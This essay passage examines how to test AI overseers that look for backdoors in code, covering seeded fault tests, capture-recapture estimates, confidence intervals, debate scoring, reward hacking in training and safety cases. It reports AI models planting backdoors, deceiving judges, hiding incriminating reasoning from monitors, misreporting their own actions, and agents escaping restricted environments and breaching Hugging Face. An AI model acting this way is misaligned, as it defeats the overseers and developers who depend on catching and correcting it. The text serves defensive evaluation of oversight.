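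Neither account describes a controlled experiment. Mozilla credits more capable models as well as the new system, and does not say how much each contributed. OpenAI's code reviewer, described by Trębacz and colleagues, improved through searching the repository and running code together, so the effect of running code can't be separated out. None of these results concerns planted backdoors.

Reading the code remains useful because it can show what to run. Claude Opus 4.6 found a flaw in the image library CGIF that depended on a very specific sequence of operations. Anthropic noted that tests could have run every line and branch without exposing it. Claude understood the library's compression method, so it could work out which input would cause the failure. An AI reviewer could similarly help LILY by suggesting inputs for suspicious conditions or writing better harnesses for code that the fuzzer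 doesn't reach.

An agent looking for a backdoor, though, needs to know what would count as proof. Crashes and memory errors are easy to recognise automatically, and Mozilla's system relies heavily on them. A program with a backdoor may appear to work perfectly while letting in someone who should have no access. The team therefore has to provide a rule that the agent can test, such as "nobody can read this file without a valid password". Dolan-Gavitt's hidden string provides such a rule.

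Requiring proof also lowers the detection rate. Suppose that one change in 1,000 contains a backdoor, and that an agent flags 80% of backdoored changes and 10% of clean ones by reading the code. Its precision is then about 0.8%. If the agent reports only what it can reproduce, it might reproduce 60% of the backdoors it flagged by reading and raise false alarms on 0.1% of clean changes. Precision would rise to about 32%, but the detection rate would fall from 80% to 48%.

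For most code, this would be a good trade because false alarms cause so much work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a project by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. For high-risk code, a team could still have a person look at the suspicions that the agent failed to reproduce.

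## What a test of an overseer has to show

In the last example, we assumed that the agent flagged 80% of the backdoored changes. A team with a real overseer has to measure this rate, and it can't do that by watching the overseer at work.

Suppose an overseer reviews 100,000 changes in a year, and a security team investigates every flag. The team learns the precision, because it finds out which flags were right. It also learns the false-alarm rate almost exactly, because nearly all the changes are clean. But any missed backdoors are among the roughly 98,000 changes the overseer accepted, and nobody looks at those again. If the team has confirmed nine backdoors, its records would look the same whether the overseer had missed one more, for a detection rate of 90%, or 900 more, for a rate of about 1%.

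Checking a random sample of accepted work helps a little. OpenAI does this when monitoring its AI agents. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, classifiers that are cheap to run screen the agents' activity first, and OpenAI still sends a random 5% of what they clear to the next stage. (Its most advanced training runs and internal Codex traffic go straight to that stage.) Sampling is a good way to find common misses, but it finds rare ones only by luck. If the overseer in the example had missed ten backdoors, a 5% sample would have a 60% chance of containing none of them.

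A sample without any backdoors doesn't prove much either. When something has not happened in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). A clean sample of 4,900 changes would still allow for up to about 60 missed backdoors among the 98,000, even if the second reviewers recognised every backdoor they saw.

### Planting faults and counting overlaps

Researchers can count an overseer's misses only if they know where the faults are. In a seeded test, they put known faults into programs, give those programs to the overseer along with clean ones, and count how many it flags.

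The method comes from software testing. In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed seeding a program with artificial errors to estimate how many real ones it contained:

real faults = real faults found × seeded faults / seeded faults found

If testers find 15 of 20 planted faults and 6 real ones, they have presumably found 75% of the real faults too, so the program had 8 and 2 remain. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If testers are only half as likely to find a real fault, the program had 16 and 10 remain.

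Biologists count fish in much the same way. They catch 100, mark them and put them back. If 20 of the next 100 fish they catch have marks, the lake holds about 500. With two reviewers, nobody needs to plant anything, because the first reviewer's findings can serve as the marked fish:

total faults = found by A × found by B / found by both

This is capture-recapture, and the estimate of about 300 issues in the three projects Echo searched relies on the same reasoning. The formula assumes that the reviewers find faults independently. If both tend to find the same easy faults, the overlap is too large and the estimate of the total is too low.

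Song's experiment shows how far off the estimate can be, because Song knew there were 150 planted errors. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. The formula gives a total of 102, which is about a third too low.

A stronger correlation would be more misleading. Suppose that a program contains 100 backdoors, that two reviewers each find half, and that their misses have a correlation of 0.6. Together they find 60, including 40 that both found. The formula estimates a total of about 63, so the team would conclude that only about three backdoors were left, when in fact 40 were.

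Capture-recapture also needs a reasonable number of findings, and two reviewers of real code may not find a single backdoor between them. So it is mainly useful for ordinary bugs, and measuring backdoor detection requires seeding code with known backdoors.

### Building the test set

A test needs many clean programs, because without any, an overseer that flags everything gets a perfect score. The study behind the 10.0% estimate had none. An overseer that raises no false alarms on 100 clean programs could still have a false-alarm rate of 3%, which would mean 3,000 in 100,000 clean changes. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean programs with no false alarms. Someone also has to check that the programs are clean, because Lohrbeer found changed behaviour in so much honest code.

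Clean and backdoored programs should differ only in the backdoor. If an AI model rewrote the backdoored programs and people wrote the clean ones, the overseer could tell them apart by style. The simplest fix is to have the same author write both, with the same instructions apart from the request for a backdoor.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), an audit of tests for AI agents, records separately whether such a shortcut existed, whether the agent used it, and whether the agent's score overstated its ability as a result. So if testers discover that all the backdoored files share telltale formatting, they should read the overseer's explanations to see whether it relied on the formatting. The audit also found a task in which inconsistent settings could force a score of zero whatever the agent did. A seeded test has the same problem if a supposed backdoor doesn't work, because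 an overseer that correctly accepts the harmless program is marked as having missed a backdoor.

The backdoors in a test have to be about as hard to detect as the ones the overseer is meant to catch. Engels and colleagues described the backdoors in their tests as fairly obvious, as did Quesma's researchers. Testers can get some idea of the difficulty by first asking skilled people to find a sample of the backdoors. They should also report results for each type of backdoor. Suppose that 80% of the backdoors in a test are of an easy type, which the overseer always catches, and 20% are of a hard type, which it catches half the time. The overall detection rate is 90%, but an author who plants only the hard type will succeed half the time.

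Whoever writes the backdoored code for the test should also be as capable as the authors the overseer will face in use. If the code comes from a company's newest model, the best stand-in is usually that same model, instructed to plant backdoors. OpenAI tests its closed environments this way, by having teams of its strongest models try to get out (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). The approach relies on the model making a real effort, because a model that held back would make the overseer look better than it is.

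Attempts that produce no working backdoor need their own column in the results. If they count as wins for the overseer, as they did in Backdoor Code, the overseer's score will fall as backdoor writers improve, even if it still catches the same share of working backdoors.

Program size matters because an overseer hardly has to search a short program, while in a release with 100,000 changed lines, deciding where to look may be most of the work. Large programs also contain ordinary bugs, which can lead an overseer to flag a backdoored program for the wrong reason. A test should therefore count a detection only if the overseer identifies the responsible lines or the trigger. If an overseer flagged 90% of backdoored programs, but its explanations were wrong as often as those that Alexopoulos and colleagues checked, it would have found the backdoor in only 26% to 49% of those programs.

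The test cases must be new to the overseer, used neither to train it nor to adjust its instructions. The wording that worked best on one set of functions helped Liu and Gao's model much less on new ones. It is safest to adjust the overseer on one set of programs and keep another set aside for the final test.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, as Wolfe and colleagues found in a visual search experiment, so a test with equal numbers of clean and backdoored programs will probably overstate how well human reviewers perform. Airport security addresses this by projecting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage. A software team could similarly add 50 changes with planted backdoors to a queue of 100,000, as long as someone with a list of them stops each one before release. An AI overseer that judges each change in a fresh session can't track how common backdoors are, but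 its test should still use the same instructions as its daily work.

### Faults made by people, by models and by accident

People can design subtle faults and explain what is wrong with them, as OpenAI's contractors did for CriticGPT. This work is expensive, so the resulting test sets tend to be small, and they reflect what people think a subtle fault looks like. A reviewer can also do better on inserted faults than on natural ones, as CriticGPT did when contractors compared its critiques with those written by people.

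Models can easily produce thousands of backdoored programs, and these are the most relevant test cases when the suspected author is a model. But many of the backdoors don't work, so each needs a secret test to confirm that it does, and a model may reuse the same few ideas. An overseer from the same model family as the author may be unusually good at detecting those ideas, or it may share the author's blind spots. A test should include several authors to show which of these happens.

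Natural faults are the most realistic in that nobody designed them for a test. But someone had to find them, so the set leaves out the kinds that reviewers tend to miss. Most are also accidents, so nobody tried to hide them. Real planted backdoors would be ideal, but few are publicly known. Three of the 13 backdoors in LILY's benchmark were real, and all three are famous enough to be in an AI overseer's training data.

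A team worried about a capable AI author would probably do best to test the overseer mostly on backdoors written by models, with a smaller set written by skilled people to cover techniques the models don't produce, and a few real cases as a check. The team should score each group separately, because if an overseer does much better on one group than on another, the average mostly reflects how many of each the team included.

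### Forty-five out of fifty

Suppose that an overseer catches 45 of 50 seeded backdoors. Its measured detection rate is 90%, but another 50 backdoors of the same kind would probably give a slightly different result. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

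Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of backdoors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If researchers ran many such tests and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

| Result | Measured rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 450 of 500 | 90% | 87% to 92% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |

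An overseer that catches 45 of 50 backdoors could miss between 4% and 21% of backdoors like them. The top of that range is about five times the bottom, which matters to anyone deciding whether the overseer is good enough. The last row shows why a perfect score is less impressive than it looks.

Comparing overseers takes even more data. If one catches 45 of 50 backdoors and another catches 40 of a different 50, chance could explain the difference. A test that is likely to distinguish a true detection rate of 90% from one of 80% needs about 200 backdoors for each overseer, or somewhat fewer if both review the same programs.

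The calculation also assumes that the 50 results are independent. If an author wrote ten variants of each of five ideas, an overseer that recognises one variant will probably recognise the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between results for variants of the same idea, 50 backdoors provide about as much information as 9 independent ones, so the first row of the table would be closer to the truth than the second. Repeated runs on the same backdoors, such as LILY's 260 runs on 13 commits, have the same problem.

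A confidence interval doesn't account for differences between the backdoors in the test and those in use. If the 50 backdoors all add a way to log in, the range of 79% to 96% applies only to backdoors of that kind. A larger test of the same kind would narrow the range, but the range still wouldn't apply to other kinds of backdoor.

### Whether truthful advice wins

When an overseer gets advice from another AI, as in debate, a test can also ask whether honest advice does better than dishonest advice. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, proposed a measure for this, the agent score difference. A judge has to choose between two answers after hearing from a more capable model, the agent. The researchers run the procedure twice. In one run, the agent argues for the true answer, and in the other for the false answer. Each time, they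 record the probability that the judge gives to the answer the agent argued for:

agent score difference = log(probability when truthful) − log(probability when deceptive)

If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a deceptive one with probability 0.6, the difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. A positive value means the agent does better by telling the truth. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs.

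Earlier debate experiments mostly measured how often the judge was right. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that this depends on how honest the agent already is. In a small trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who simply believed it would be right just as often while providing no oversight. The agent score difference for this judge is log(1) − log(1) = 0, because the judge assigns a probability of 1 to the agent's answer whether the agent is truthful or deceptive.

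In code review, an overseer that accepts every assurance from the model will nearly always be right if nearly all of the model's code is sound. A test has to include false assurances to show whether the overseer can reject them.

The researchers tried their measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, replacing the logarithms with a score that runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored about 1.4, the judge alone 1.24, and a judge who heard a single argument and couldn't reply 1.23. When the judge could question the one agent, the score fell to between 0.28 and 0.37. Talking to the agent seems to have made this judge much easier to mislead, which is a reason for caution when an overseer asks whoever wrote suspicious code to explain it. A person or a more capable judge might well gain more from asking questions.

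Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call their experiment a small demonstration. It used simple problems, a single weak judge, and models instructed to imitate deception. The score is also an average. If honesty scores 1.4 on 95 programs and −1 on the other five, the average is 1.28, which looks good even though the author does better by lying on those five. Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at the worst cases as well, because one piece of vulnerable code that gets through could let an AI system copy itself out of the company's control. The score shows what an author would gain by lying to the overseer, but it doesn't replace the detection and false-alarm rates.

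### The value of a clean verdict

When an overseer accepts a program, the chance that the program contains a backdoor should fall. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability, where b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

chance of a backdoor after acceptance = b(1 − d) / (b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f))

With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the results are:

| Detection rate | If 1 in 10,000 programs has a backdoor | If 1 in 10 has a backdoor |
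|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10,900 | 9.3% |
| 50% | 1 in 19,600 | 5.4% |
| 90% | 1 in 98,000 | 1.1% |

With a detection rate of 10%, the verdict barely changes the probability that the code contains a backdoor. The resulting probability of 1 in 10,900 is low almost entirely because of the assumption that backdoors are rare, which nobody has checked.

Uncertainty in the detection rate also makes the results calculated from it uncertain. For the overseer that caught 45 of 50, the 1.1% in the last row could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.4%.

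Further clean verdicts from the same overseer add little, because it will probably overlook the same thing each time.

### Verdicts as training rewards

If a team uses an overseer's verdict only to decide whether to accept a program, a miss lets in one bad program. A miss can do more harm in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high score, or reward. If the reward depends on the overseer's verdict, training rewards the model for each fault the overseer misses, so the model learns to write more code with similar faults.

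A low detection rate doesn't always mean that training favours backdoored code. Suppose the model earns 1 point for accepted code and nothing for flagged code. If the overseer flags 10% of backdoored code and 2% of clean code, the model averages 0.90 points for backdoored code and 0.98 for clean code, so clean code has a slight advantage.

The incentive changes if the bad code has some other benefit. Suppose a model's honest solutions to a hard task pass the tests 60% of the time, while shortcuts that only appear to solve the task pass 95% of the time. After the overseer's false alarms, an honest solution scores 0.59 points on average. At a detection rate d, a shortcut scores 0.95 × (1 − d), which is 0.86 points when d is 10%. Honest solutions score higher only if the overseer catches at least 38% of the shortcuts. Ordinary training is more likely to produce these shortcuts, known as reward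 hacking, than deliberate backdoors, but an overseer that misses either will reward it.

Training can also make a measured detection rate obsolete. Suppose half of a model's faults are of a type the overseer catches 95% of the time, and the other half are of a type it catches 25% of the time. The overseer's detection rate is 60%. If training removes the first type because it rarely earns a reward, only the second type remains and the detection rate falls to 25%. The model now produces fewer faults and the overseer flags far fewer, so the process looks like a success. A team can check for this with a second overseer whose verdicts never affect the reward.

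OpenAI's recommended precautions for this kind of training include checking the tasks for loopholes and adjusting automated graders to penalise models that exploit them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also advises against showing graders the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model whose reasoning affects its reward may learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. That would make the reasoning less useful to a monitor.

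### When a result expires

A detection rate applies only to the combination of author, overseer, instructions and type of code that was tested. If any of these changes, the new combination should be tested again. A new author may be able to plant backdoors that the old one could not, and a new overseer may perform worse than the old one. Quesma, for example, found that GPT-5.4 did much worse than GPT-5.2-Codex.

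New models now arrive faster than people can easily build tests. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6 Astra nearly ready less than a month after releasing Astra. OpenAI dropped the successor's release partly because the new model was more deceptive about what it had done. A later model can therefore be more likely to misbehave than its predecessor, which would raise the base rate and might also lower the detection rate. The UK's AI Security Institute acknowledges in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee the most advanced systems.

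Two sets of seeded programs are useful. A fixed set shows whether a new overseer is better or worse than the last one, but it gives little evidence of how well the overseer will do against new authors, and it may eventually end up in training data. The other set has to be new each time, with backdoors written by the latest author. If a team can't build a new set before a model starts writing code, it should treat the old detection rate as probably too high and have people review more of the important changes.

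### Detection rates in a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any company continues reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually be as rigorous as a safety case, and by November it was calling some of its own reviews safety cases.

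Much of OpenAI's proposal is about monitoring. It recommends live monitoring with a high detection rate, urgent alerts to a person on duty and an automatic pause before a model can do harm. It also recommends tracking whether models can distinguish tests from real use, since a model that behaves well only in tests would produce misleading evidence. The proposal covers reinforcement learning, not later use, so it doesn't directly address code a model writes for customers.

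A safety case has to establish how much harm one missed attempt could do before anyone can judge whether a monitor's detection rate is high enough. Suppose that a model makes ten attempts at something harmful, and that the monitor has an independent 90% chance of catching each one. The monitor is almost certain to catch at least one attempt, which may be enough if the company then stops the model and undoes the damage. But the chance of catching all ten is only 35%. If a single miss could be disastrous, a 99% chance of catching all ten requires a detection rate of 99.9%, and showing this would take about 3,000 seeded attempts without a miss.

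The headings of OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) indicate that the company tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its internal traffic, and has people and models try to defeat the monitors. OpenAI has reported one result from a simulation of July's attack on Hugging Face. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the new system would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is useful evidence that the alert would have come in time. But OpenAI had studied the attack before it improved the monitors, so the simulation did not test them on a new case, as a good test would.

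In September, the monitors faced a new case when a model found a way onto the internet. They flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But one success in one trial gives a Wilson interval of about 21% to 100% for the detection rate. And we know about this case because the monitors caught it, so we can't use it to estimate how many they missed.

Outside assessors may provide better evidence. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will publish its methods and list any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request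 removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

If a system has several layers of monitoring, they need to be tested together, because monitors, like code reviewers, can miss the same attempts. Running every layer on the same seeded cases measures the combined miss rate directly, without having to guess how correlated their misses are.

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers usually argue that a system is safe under stated conditions and when people use it as intended. Even when the tests are good, this approach doesn't suit backdoors well, because attackers look for conditions that nobody stated. Seeded tests can partly make up for this by including someone who tries to defeat the overseer, but they cover only the attacks that person thinks of.

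Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. He expects assessors to rely on unprincipled judgements and companies to press for approval. This is a serious problem for assessing whole models, which are his subject, and a good detection rate would not solve it. But detection is one of the few parts of a safety case that people can test with numbers. If the safety case requires a detection rate of 95% and the overseer catches 45 of 50 seeded backdoors, the test has not established that rate, even if the company wants to continue.
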